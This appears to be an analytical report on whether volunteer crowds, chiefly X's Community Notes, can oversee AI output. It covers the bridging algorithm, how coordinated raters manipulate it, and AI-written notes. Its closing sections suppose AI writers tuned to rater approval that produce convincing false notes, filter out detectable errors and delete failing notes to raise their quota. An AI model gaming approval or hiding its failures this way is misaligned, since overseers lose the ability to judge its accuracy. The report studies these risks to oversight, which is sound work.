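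*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's part in this by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had about 25% fewer questions and answers than the comparison predicted. The average reduction over the six months was smaller, at 15%, because people took up ChatGPT gradually.

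The moderators' strike can't explain this result, since the data end in May 2023. The researchers consider 25% a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites must have used ChatGPT too. No similar estimate covers the much larger fall since then, and one would be hard to make now that AI is good at mathematics and has affected most technical forums. Still, explanations other than AI seem unlikely to account for a fall of 99%. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 in the surveys described in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

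Stack Overflow seems to have lost hard questions as well as the easy ones that took up its experts' time. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify questions about the programming language Python. Three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of basic questions had fallen from about a third to 6.7%, while the share of advanced ones had risen from 15% to 53.8%. But the total number of questions had fallen far more sharply. If Python questions are typical, the site went from about 16,000 advanced questions a month to about 2,200.

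Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell about as much among people who had already posted more than 100 times as among new users. Answers fell by 22% after ChatGPT's release, more than any other kind of post, according to *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024). The votes posts received hardly changed, so the remaining posts don't seem to have been worse, at least in the first six months.

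Stack Overflow's head of community has replied that those predicting the site's demise are confusing a change in how people get knowledge with the loss of that knowledge, as Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports. That may be right about the site's archive of roughly 36 million answers. But overseeing AI outputs would require the people who wrote those answers, because old answers can't check new ones.

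### Tedious work and lost reasons to visit

AI can shrink a volunteer crowd by giving it tedious work or by removing its reason to visit. The evidence that tedious work drives volunteers away is mostly testimony. Stack Overflow's moderators complained about the volume of bad answers, and Wikipedia's editors said AI cases were overwhelming them before they restricted AI text. Some people probably quit over this, but nobody has measured how many.

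The evidence for the second is much better. Programmers came to Stack Overflow because they were stuck, and some of them stayed to help others. If a chatbot answers their question, they no longer have that reason to come, or the chance to stay and help. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* raises the possibility that chatbots could have had the opposite effect by making answers easier to write, but the post counts suggest that this effect was small. *Coding Alone?* found a related change on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. As people took up AI tools, their output became less closely tied to their participation in public reviews and discussions. Reddit, where people come largely for one another's company, has had no comparable decline, according to Han and colleagues.

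These losses need different remedies. A good filter for AI text would spare volunteers some tedious work, but it wouldn't bring back a programmer whose question a chatbot has already answered.

People recruited specifically to review AI output wouldn't be there to get answers themselves, so Stack Overflow's collapse doesn't mean they would leave too. But their work could easily become duller as the AI improves. If checking an answer takes five minutes and one in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds an error about every 50 minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours on average. The remaining errors might matter more, but few people will spend that much of their free time looking for one.

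### Turnover on Community Notes

Volunteers on X's Community Notes have a different motive. Many want to correct something they think is false, often something a political opponent posted. They seem to be losing interest faster than they used to. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. Writers whose notes never appear publicly are especially likely to leave, and only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025 appeared.

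Yet the supply of notes has held up. People wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 a month between September 2025 and March 2026, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The retention figures cover an earlier period and count people instead of notes, so the two findings don't conflict. Retention may also have fallen partly because X opened the programme to more countries in 2023 and 2024, since the earliest members tend to be the keenest.

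A crowd with high turnover can keep its size if enough new people join. If authors leave at a constant monthly rate, keeping 63% after six months means losing about 7% a month, and keeping 44% means losing about 13%. At the higher rate, X would need roughly 70% more new authors to keep the same number active. Recruiting them may be easy for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, but each replacement starts without experience. It would be much harder for a project that needed reviewers who understood virology.

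### What might keep volunteers

The oldest remedy is to treat newcomers better. *Tea & Sympathy* (Morgan, Bouterse and colleagues, 2013) describes the Teahouse, a pilot project to welcome and support new Wikipedia editors, but reports only preliminary results. Halfaker and colleagues found that good-faith newcomers who got a message from another editor had about twice the odds of staying. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because they counted messages over two months, and people who kept editing had more time to receive one. They also cite earlier research in which personal messages encouraged people to continue more than standard welcomes did. But personal messages take up the time of experienced volunteers, who are already in short supply.

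The Foundation's plans for 2026–27 include a combined home page for newcomers and moderators and step-by-step guidance for writing articles. According to The Signpost, it will judge the home page partly by whether editors return within two weeks, and the guidance by whether the resulting articles are deleted less often than others. These are sensible early measures, but two weeks is too short to show whether an editor will still be reviewing in a year. People who choose to follow the guidance may also already be more careful, so the Foundation would learn more by offering it to a random half of newcomers.

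Wasting less of volunteers' work might help more, because it would improve the job for everyone. On Community Notes, where most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, raters gave 908 ratings for every human-written note that X showed. At ten seconds per rating, each shown note took two and a half hours of volunteers' time. R Street suggests directing raters' attention to writers whose notes usually succeed. This would put more notes in front of readers, but beginners' notes would get even fewer ratings, and writers whose notes haven't been shown are already the ones who tend to leave. X could reserve some ratings for first notes, so that newcomers at least got a verdict.

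Payment is the most direct remedy and the least tested. Paid raters did good work in the fact-checking experiments, but the jobs were too short to show whether people would keep going. For Community Notes, the cost might be manageable. Raters supplied about five million ratings a month over the seven months R Street covered. At ten seconds each, those ratings would take about 14,000 hours a month. Paying raters the $21 to $42 an hour that Wiki Education's editors could earn for assessing articles would cost $300,000 to $600,000 a month. If proper checking took five minutes per rating, the cost would be thirty times as high.

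Paying reviewers would also change who takes part. It could attract people who know a subject but can't afford to work for nothing, and it would let a company assign the dull outputs that no volunteer picks. But it would also reward anyone who runs multiple accounts or pastes each task into a chatbot, as many paid workers already seem to do. A company could discourage careless reports by paying only for errors that someone else has confirmed. But reviewers would then earn nothing for correctly approving a sound answer, which would become most of their work as the AI improved.

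## Community Notes: scoring agreement between people who usually disagree

A company that pays reviewers only for confirmed errors needs a way to confirm them, and Community Notes does this without experts. Volunteers rate notes that other contributors, and now AI writers, propose for misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter). According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. This kind of scoring rule is called a bridging algorithm because it rewards approval from people who usually disagree, rather than total votes.

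The pilot version, which X launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, showed the notes with the most helpful ratings. But contributors tended to approve of notes by people on their own political side, so X switched to bridging, as Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues explain in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2026).

### From proposed note to shown note

To join, people must have used X for at least six months, verified a phone number and followed the site's rules. At first they can only rate other people's notes. They earn a point when their rating matches a note's eventual verdict, and they can write notes once they have five points. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) report in *Community Notes* that raters choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and can give reasons, such as good sources or neutral language.

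Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". X recalculates the scores about once an hour. If a note passes, X displays it under the post after a short delay. If enough people from different camps reject it, its status becomes "Not Helpful" and X does not show it to the public. More ratings can change the status in either direction until X locks it, usually when the note is two weeks old.

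X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring. Few other large review systems allow this, and much of the evidence below depends on it.

### The scoring formula

The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then predicts how rater u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general level of ratings across all raters and notes.
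- i_u is the rater's generosity, or how much more readily than others this person rates notes as helpful.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it.
- f_u is the rater's position on a single line of opinion.
- f_n is the note's position on the same line.

The product f_u·f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm chooses all these values together so that its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. It places two raters near each other if they have rated the same notes alike, using no information about anyone's politics.

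According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main conditions for showing a note are that it is helpful enough (i_n is at least 0.40) and not too one-sided (f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5). The note must also pass other checks, such as having a minimum surplus of helpful ratings over unhelpful ones.

Suppose that raters belong to two camps, with f_u = −1 for everyone on the left and f_u = +1 for everyone on the right. Suppose also that μ + i_u is 0.3 for everybody. Three notes each get 100 ratings:

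- **A note only the left likes.** All 90 left-wing raters call it helpful and all 10 right-wing raters call it unhelpful. The values that fit these ratings are i_n = 0.2 and f_n = −0.5, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. X doesn't show the note, although 90% of raters approved of it.
- **A note most people on both sides like.** Each camp supplies 50 raters, and 40 of each 50 call it helpful. The average rating is 0.8 in both camps, so the raters' positions explain nothing. That gives f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5, and X shows the note with only 80% approval.
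- **A note only the left has rated.** All 100 raters are left-wing and all call it helpful. Their ratings exceed 0.3 by 0.7, which could mean either that the note is very good or that it is very left-wing.

In the last case, the ratings alone don't determine i_n and f_n, so the result depends on the algorithm's penalty for large values, which is five times as high for i_n as for f_n. The algorithm therefore attributes only a sixth of the 0.7 to the note's helpfulness, making i_n about 0.12 and f_n about −0.58. The note stays hidden unless people on the right also rate it helpful.

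### Why good notes need many ratings

The penalty also means that a note with few ratings needs very strong support. Take each rating and subtract μ + i_u + f_u·f_n. The remainder, called the residual, is the part of the rating that the rater's generosity and opinions don't explain. Laprevotte shows that if a note has k ratings with an average residual of r, then

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97).

It is as if every note began with about nine imaginary ratings whose residuals were zero. To reach 0.40, the average residual must be at least 0.40(1 + 8.97/k):

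| Ratings (k) | Average residual needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.44 |

In the example above, no residual can be higher than 0.7. A note that everyone in both camps likes could therefore appear after 12 ratings, while one that 80% of each camp likes would need 36. A note that 70% of each camp likes would never quite qualify, however many ratings it received.

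This makes it harder for luck or a few friends to get a bad note shown, but it also leaves many promising notes waiting. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every check except the one on i_n. About a third had an average residual above 0.40, so X would eventually have shown them if similar ratings had kept arriving. Of those at least 180 days old, 44% got no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% got none after the third. Some of these notes probably had lucky early ratings and would have scored lower with more ratings, but in most cases volunteers stopped rating them before anyone could find out.

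Under this formula, an extra helpful rating can cause a note to stop being shown. If the rater likes nearly every note, the rating may have a residual below 0.40, which lowers the average of a note that is only just passing.

These calculations describe X's main scoring model. X uses variants for newer regions, smaller languages and certain topics. Since November 2025, it has also run a model that can show notes with fewer ratings.

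### Accurate but late

The notes that people have audited are mostly accurate. In a 2024 JAMA study by Matthew Allen and co-authors, cited by Laprevotte, medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which contributors and professional fact-checkers usually agreed about the same posts. But the crowd isn't fully independent of professional fact-checkers, because some notes cite their work. Stewart and colleagues report that 12% of notes citing a professional fact-check were shown, compared with 8.3% of all notes.

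Notes also change what people do. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that a note cuts later reposts by 45% to 62%. Mohammadi and colleagues report that in X's own experiments, users who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share it.

But most of a post's audience has usually seen it before a note appears. The average delay was 26 hours in the research that Truong and colleagues cite, and other estimates range from 15 to 66 hours. The estimates cover different periods, and a few very slow notes can raise an average a lot. Even where the estimated delay was 15 hours, a post had typically reached 80% of its audience before its note appeared.

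If a note halves a post's spread over the last 20% of its audience, it prevents about 10% of the total spread. Only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note ever had a note shown, so notes would prevent about 1.4% of the spread across all posts with proposed notes. This is a rough estimate, partly because it assumes that posts with and without shown notes would have spread equally far. But it fits a study that Laprevotte cites, which found that introducing Community Notes did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

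People spot falsehoods much faster than the crowd agrees on a note. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a study of more than 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones had a reply debunking them within two hours, while notes on such posts took about 24 hours. A volunteer crowd reviewing an AI system might well flag problems quickly too, but take much longer to agree on them.

### Most notes get no verdict

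The monthly share of notes that X showed peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. It has since recovered somewhat. X showed 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data, which run from November 2025 to August 2026.

Of the notes submitted up to January 2025, X showed 8.3%, and 87.7% stayed at "Needs More Ratings". The crowd rejected only about 4%, so most of the notes that weren't shown were undecided rather than judged bad. Coverage, the share of proposed notes the crowd decided on, was therefore about 12%, and this excludes misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note.

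The gaps are largest where people disagree most. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, sorted some of the notes by topic and calculated how many X had shown:

| Topic | Notes shown |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

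Notes on contested topics may be worse on average, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked at misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which somebody had proposed an accurate note. X never showed the note in 74% of cases.

Small languages have a different problem, a shortage of raters. Only 1,921 of the 2.3 million notes were in Greek. X showed 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes that had at least five ratings. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings each note received, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language communities they studied, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after this adjustment. So the rule works about the same across most languages, but only when there are enough raters.

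### Meta's version

Meta built its own Community Notes from X's published algorithm and launched it in the United States in 2025, replacing the professional fact-checkers it had paid there. That September, the Meta executive Guy Rosen announced that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes, of which Meta had published 6%, or about 900, as Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* (2025) reports.

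The programme has grown since. Meta now says it publishes twice as many notes a day as independent fact-checkers did fact-checks, according to Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*. But the notes seem to appear on different posts from those that fact-checkers choose. Indicator found notes on only 3.0% of Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% for X.

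In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, published *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed extending the system to other countries. It wrote that delays and the small number of published notes "raise serious doubts" about how well the system can deal with harmful misinformation, and it was concerned that disinformation networks could abuse the system. It recommended leaving out some countries, at least at first, including those at war, those with a history of large disinformation networks, and repressive ones where contributors could be in danger if identified. Laprevotte's account of this report attributes the judgement to Meta and overstates it, saying the company has concluded that its system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to other countries.

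The Board had to rely mostly on research about X because Meta gave it only high-level figures. One of its examples came from the riots that followed the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England. Five prominent accounts that were spreading false information on X posted 1,060 times at the height of the riots, and only one of those posts got a note.

In June 2026, Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it would implement the Board's recommendation in part. By September it had begun testing in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. It still publishes notes only in the United States. Waiting to publish protects readers from bad notes, but it doesn't protect contributors in repressive countries, who risk exposure as soon as they sign up.

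### Raters who act in bad faith

The algorithm's mistakes are hard to count because nobody can observe how helpful a real note truly is. So Truong and colleagues simulated notes and raters whose true qualities they had chosen, then ran X's published code on the simulated ratings.

Truong and colleagues began with an easy case in which 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes. The algorithm failed to show only 1.3% of the helpful notes. They then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with about 1.8 million ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X. Every rater was still honest, but the algorithm failed to show a much larger share of the helpful notes. They put that share at 30% to 40% under the most favourable assumptions in one passage and above 40% in another. It rose above 80% when raters differed greatly in how generously they rated.

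The penalty probably explains part of this, because a cautious rule will always miss some good notes near the threshold. A note whose true helpfulness is 0.45 needs about 72 ratings to pass under the formula above, and many notes never get that many.

Showing bad notes was a less serious problem in the most favourable case. Some of the shown notes fell short of the threshold, but on average the shown notes were only about 1% less helpful than a perfect selection. But when the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of those shown fell short of it.

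Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated poor notes normally but voted down helpful ones. When there were fewer of these raters, the algorithm filtered out most of them, because it ignores people whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. But when about 12% of raters consistently acted in bad faith, they changed so many verdicts that their ratings matched often enough to pass the filter. The system then showed only unhelpful notes.

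A group that voted down only one side's notes had to be larger, about 20% of raters, to suppress almost all of that side's helpful notes while the other side's appeared as usual. When the honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political side, a group as small as 5% could be enough.

Andreou and Sirivianos counted 1.07 million people on X who had rated at least ten notes, so an attacker would need nearly 130,000 accounts of average activity to reach 12%. But a small minority of raters cast most of the ratings, so fewer accounts could presumably do the same damage if they were very active.

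Several of the simulation's assumptions favour the attackers. The bad raters can tell which notes are helpful, and in the 12% scenario they are active every day. Other assumptions favour the algorithm, because the simulated people differ along a single dimension of opinion, which matches the formula. The simulation also leaves out some of X's defences. X looks for groups of accounts that rate the same notes together, tries to predict which notes will lose their status, and delays some notes to collect more ratings, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues explain in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). So the 12% figure is better evidence that the core algorithm has a breaking point than of where that point lies on X.

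Two studies used X's real ratings to examine how Community Notes could be manipulated. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, found that coordinated accounts could make some poor notes appear to have support from opposing camps. X has since deployed mitigations. Laprevotte estimated that one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, while five working together could get only 4.0% of their targets shown.

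This imbalance arises because a note needs broad agreement to be accepted, which makes blocking a note easier than getting one accepted. If a crowd reviewed AI outputs in the same way, using notes to report faults, the developer's supporters could block true reports much more easily than its rivals could get false ones accepted.

### Asking people at random

Raters on Community Notes mostly choose which notes to rate, usually from posts in their feeds. As a check on these ratings, X also shows some notes to users at random and labels the resulting ratings in its public data. If a determined group got a bad note shown publicly, users who saw it at random would probably rate it lower.

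For notes that X showed between November 2025 and August 2026, 90.8% of the random raters' ratings were "helpful", excluding the few "somewhat helpful" ones. By comparison, about 60% of all ratings on Community Notes are "helpful", but that figure includes ratings of notes that X never showed.

Laprevotte used the same check to test a rule that would show more notes. X would show a new note if its ratings, judged by the amount of support and opposition from each camp, were at least as strong as those of five notes X had already shown. The rule would have added 35,945 notes, or 39% more. Random raters found 85.8% of these helpful, about the same as for the notes that X showed but the rule would have rejected (86.5%). A looser version would have added 139,019 notes, more than X showed in total, and random raters found 82.7% of them helpful.

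X could probably show more than twice as many notes if it accepted a moderate fall in approval. But the stricter version already made it easier for manipulators to get notes shown. Five accounts could get 17.7% of their targets shown instead of 4.0%, although one account could suppress only 5.6% of its targets instead of 24.4%.

Randomly selected raters might miss a convincing mistake, because they see the same short text and links as everyone else and don't have to open the links. Their ratings are less biased by self-selection, but still measure approval rather than accuracy.

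### Why agreement is evidence of accuracy

People with opposing views tend to make opposite mistakes. A false note that favors the left will probably annoy the right, so if both sides approve of a note, political bias is unlikely to be the reason.

Suppose that half of all proposed notes are accurate and that each camp approves of 60% of the accurate ones. Suppose also that every inaccurate note favors one camp, which approves of 60% of such notes, while the other camp approves of only 10%. If we know only that the left approved of a note, it has a 63% chance of being accurate. If both camps approved, the chance rises to 86%.

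The improvement is smaller if the camps share some misconceptions. If one in five inaccurate notes contains an error that both camps find equally convincing, a note approved by both has only a 75% chance of being accurate. More raters from the same two camps wouldn't help. In the formula, a shared error raises i_n the same way the truth does.

This matters for AI outputs because many of their errors have no political side. Neither camp has a special reason to suspect an invented citation or a subtle bug in a program. Bridging would help a crowd judge whether a chatbot's answer about abortion was fair much more than it would help them judge whether a drug dose was right, because the people most likely to notice a wrong dose would be pharmacists, who could be in either camp.

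An accurate, well-sourced note can also stay hidden because one camp refuses to accept it. X asks people whether a note is helpful, and they may say no because it is badly written, seems beside the point, or says something they don't want to be true. The 98% accuracy of the vaccine notes is therefore compatible with 74% of accurate election notes never appearing, since a rule that requires agreement can be right in nearly all its decisions and still leave too many notes undecided.

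### What a single line of opinion leaves out

The formula gives each person one position, but people disagree about more than one thing. For example, two conservatives might disagree about whether to trust public health agencies. If both call a vaccine note helpful, they have agreed despite that difference, but the algorithm may count this only as agreement between similar people.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by refitting the model to 212.9 million ratings with two positions per person instead of one. The first line matched the division between left and right. They interpreted the second as trust in institutions, because notes on vaccines and the war in Ukraine lay furthest out on it. On ratings not used to fit the model, adding the second line reduced prediction error by 6%, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%.

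They also tested whether the second line only reflected which subjects people argue about. They left out all the notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine, worked out people's positions from the other topics, and predicted how the same people had rated the missing notes. For these two topics, people's positions on the second line improved the predictions more than their positions on the first. This shows that a second kind of disagreement exists and carries over between subjects, but the name "trust in institutions" is still an interpretation.

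Disagreement along the second line is closely related to which notes appear. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right. X had shown 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding a second line to the model wouldn't by itself get the hidden notes shown, because their i_n is low in both versions and the current rule would reject them either way. Some may also be less helpful. But the single-line model loses the information that one group consistently finds them useful.

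Outside the United States, the line dividing raters might not be political. The algorithm picks whatever division best explains the ratings, and an expert told the Oversight Board that this could be whether people like a particular football star. The Board was more worried about groups that disagree with each other but share a prejudice against a minority. Raters at both ends of the line could then approve a hostile note about that minority, and the algorithm would rate it as unusually successful bridging.

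X says in its documentation that it uses a single line to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, and that it expects to add more lines as the data grow. With a second line, X would have to decide what counts as agreement. Requiring support from both ends of both lines would let even fewer notes appear, while accepting support across either line would let more appear, including some that people at one end of the other line firmly believe are wrong.

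## AI-written notes judged by human raters

Since September 2025, AI writers have proposed notes on X alongside people, but only people rate the notes. X labels the AI-written notes as AI-generated, and the bridging algorithm scores them the same way as human-written ones. This is the closest thing to a live test of whether a volunteer crowd can oversee AI output. It is a fairly easy test, because a note is only a few sentences long, cites its sources, and stays hidden from the public until enough people approve of it.

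### The 2025 proposal

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) argues that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who writes them, so AI could do much of the writing if people kept the final decision. Three of the nine authors, Brad Miller, Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter, work on Community Notes at X.

The paper also proposes training AI writers on the community's ratings. First, a reward model would learn to predict how raters with various viewpoints would rate a note. Developers would then combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score (*i_n* in the bridging formula) and tune the AI writer to produce notes that score well. Developers usually train chatbots on the preferences of a small group of labellers, but this method would draw on the whole community and reward agreement between people who usually disagree.

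Li and colleagues predicted four problems. An AI trained to get high scores might learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are false, and more capable models could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. Notes might arrive faster than volunteers could rate them. Human writers might lose interest. AI notes might also converge on a bland, inoffensive style. To help raters look past polished writing, they suggested having AI systems debate a note's merits in front of the raters. They point out that this technique comes from research on scalable oversight.

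### AI and human notes on the same posts

Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote the proposal then tested their own AI writer. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes how it worked between November 2025 and January 2026. One language model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the post needed a note and wrote it. The system declined to write notes on 29% of the posts because people were unlikely to see those posts as misleading, and on another 7% because it had too little evidence.

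It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. The researchers had 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters, whom they sorted by political leaning using scores that they calculated with X's published algorithm. The average note got these shares of "helpful" ratings:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
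| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Yet X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker blame this mainly on timing. People could write a note as soon as they saw a misleading post, but AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts that had both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI ones. The median AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note, and X's formula holds back notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X showed 27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones.

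Once they had enough ratings, AI notes did about as well as human notes, but no better. AI notes had only a small advantage when the same person rated both kinds of note on the same post. The person gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%.

Among raters who liked a note at least somewhat, 58% credited AI notes with good sources, against 51% for human notes. Raters who had some objection were less likely to call an AI note argumentative or biased than a human one (15% against 22%), but more likely to say that the post didn't need a note (37% against 26%). They often said this when the AI had taken a joke, satire or a personal opinion literally. They called AI and human notes incorrect at similar rates (24.0% and 22.6%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

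### A larger gap across the whole platform

R Street found a much larger advantage for AI notes when it compared all the notes that people and AI writers submitted between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the 31,464 notes from 24 AI writers, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Each shown AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each shown human note. Among notes that raters either approved or rejected, they approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones.

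These averages come from notes on different posts. People can write about anything, including posts that hardly anybody sees, whereas AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned. On the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose, X showed 18.0% of the *human* notes, which is twice the human average and the same as R Street's figure for AI. The choice of posts could therefore explain the whole gap. Choosing posts well saves raters' time, but it doesn't improve the notes.

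AI writers also wasted some of the raters' time. R Street found that raters judged an AI note unnecessary in 277,282 ratings, about one in six of all ratings of AI notes. One rejected note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only a joke about popular culture.

### How X's own writer uses the ratings

X's Community Writer is the most productive AI writer. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the AI model Grok. Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown notes, while using only 22% of ratings. By these figures, it took about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as other writers did.

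The Community Writer uses past and incoming ratings at nearly every step:

1. A model trained on earlier notes predicts which posts will end up with a shown note, and the system ignores most of the others. In the largest group of candidate posts, only 17% got past this step.
2. Two versions of Grok research the post and write up to three drafts each. One version has had extra training on what people found helpful in the past. Another model then picks each version's best draft by predicting what raters will think of it.
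3. Several models look for reasons to reject the draft. One predicts whether X would show it. Another compares it with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and a third checks screenshots of the cited sources against the post's images or video.
4. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every 60 seconds. It sees how raters of different political leanings voted and which complaints they ticked. Once a note has three ratings, the system can delete it if it seems very likely to fail.
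5. If X hasn't shown the note after one hour, and again after three, the system may propose a revised version.

In the largest group of posts, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. Models discarded the drafts for the other 88% before any volunteer saw them, mostly by predicting what volunteers would think. X showed notes on 946 of the posts.

### The case that this saves volunteers' time

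In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and 54% of undecided notes have fewer. Ratings on hopeless notes could have gone to promising ones. According to Miller and colleagues, 29% of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that X eventually showed, compared with 17% for notes by X's top-rated writers.

Miller and colleagues suggest that volunteers will find this more satisfying and keep rating longer. That is plausible, because writers whose notes never appear are especially likely to leave, but nobody has reported testing the idea on raters.

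The system also writes quickly. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time, excluding notes it later deleted. This speed shortens only the wait for a note to be proposed. In R Street's data, which end before June, the median time from proposal to verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones.

Each AI writer must also pass automated checks on 50 trial notes before people see its work, and X then sets its daily quota according to how well its notes do. Without such limits, a few programs could easily have submitted more notes than the volunteers could rate.

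### The case that it hides failures

A system like this selects for raters' approval at each step, which can differ from selecting for accuracy. Suppose an AI writer drafts 1,000 notes, of which 100 are false. If raters see all 1,000 drafts, they recognise 80 of the false notes and approve the other 20.

Now suppose a filter predicts the raters' verdicts perfectly. It removes the 80 false notes they would have caught, so they see only the 20 that fool them. The public still sees the same 20 false notes, so the filter has saved the raters a lot of work and done no direct harm. But an outsider can no longer tell from the ratings whether the AI writer ever makes mistakes.

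Training the AI writer on rater approval could increase the number of convincing false notes it produces, and laboratory experiments suggest this is a realistic worry. If that number rose from 20 to 60, raters would approve all 60 and the ratings would look as good as before. The crowd would still have the final say over every note, but it would be much less able to notice that the writer was getting worse.

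The Community Writer relies on more than approval. Its models can look things up and may decline to write if they can't find good sources, and the screenshot check could catch some false claims about images. Miller and colleagues don't report how many false notes these steps remove.

X's quotas also give AI writers a reason to delete failing notes. X calculates an AI writer's hit rate by subtracting its rejected notes from its shown notes and dividing by the total. If X shows 15 of a writer's last 100 notes and raters reject 5, the writer's hit rate is 10%, which allows it 50 notes a day. If it deletes those 5 before raters reject them, its hit rate is 15%, which allows 200 notes a day. Deleted notes still count towards the total, so they lower the hit rate, but by less than rejected notes do.

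Deletions can also mislead researchers. A measure like R Street's 88.8%, which counts only notes with a verdict, rises when a writer deletes failing notes before they receive one. Miller and colleagues rightly count deleted notes as low quality in their own comparisons.

The filters probably also discard some accurate notes that one political side would reject. X's algorithm wouldn't have shown these notes anyway, but researchers could have counted them as proposals. *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the American midterm elections. A year of AI-written notes hadn't solved the problem, but AI writers may not have made it worse. In R Street's data, X showed 15.8% of AI notes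 on politics and 5.7% of human ones.

### Nobody seems to have checked the shown notes

All of these studies measure raters' approval. None checked whether the AI notes that X showed were true, and no independent audit of their accuracy seems to have been published. The 2024 medical audit that found 98% of vaccine notes accurate predates AI note writers.

The "incorrect" ratings are weak evidence that AI notes are no less accurate than human ones, since they count only the errors that raters noticed. Raters also gave AI notes more credit for their sources, but raters can give that credit without opening the sources. Wiki Education's staff opened the sources cited in AI-written Wikipedia articles and found that real, relevant-looking sources often didn't support the text. The AI writers on X are newer and search for evidence before writing, so they may well do better.

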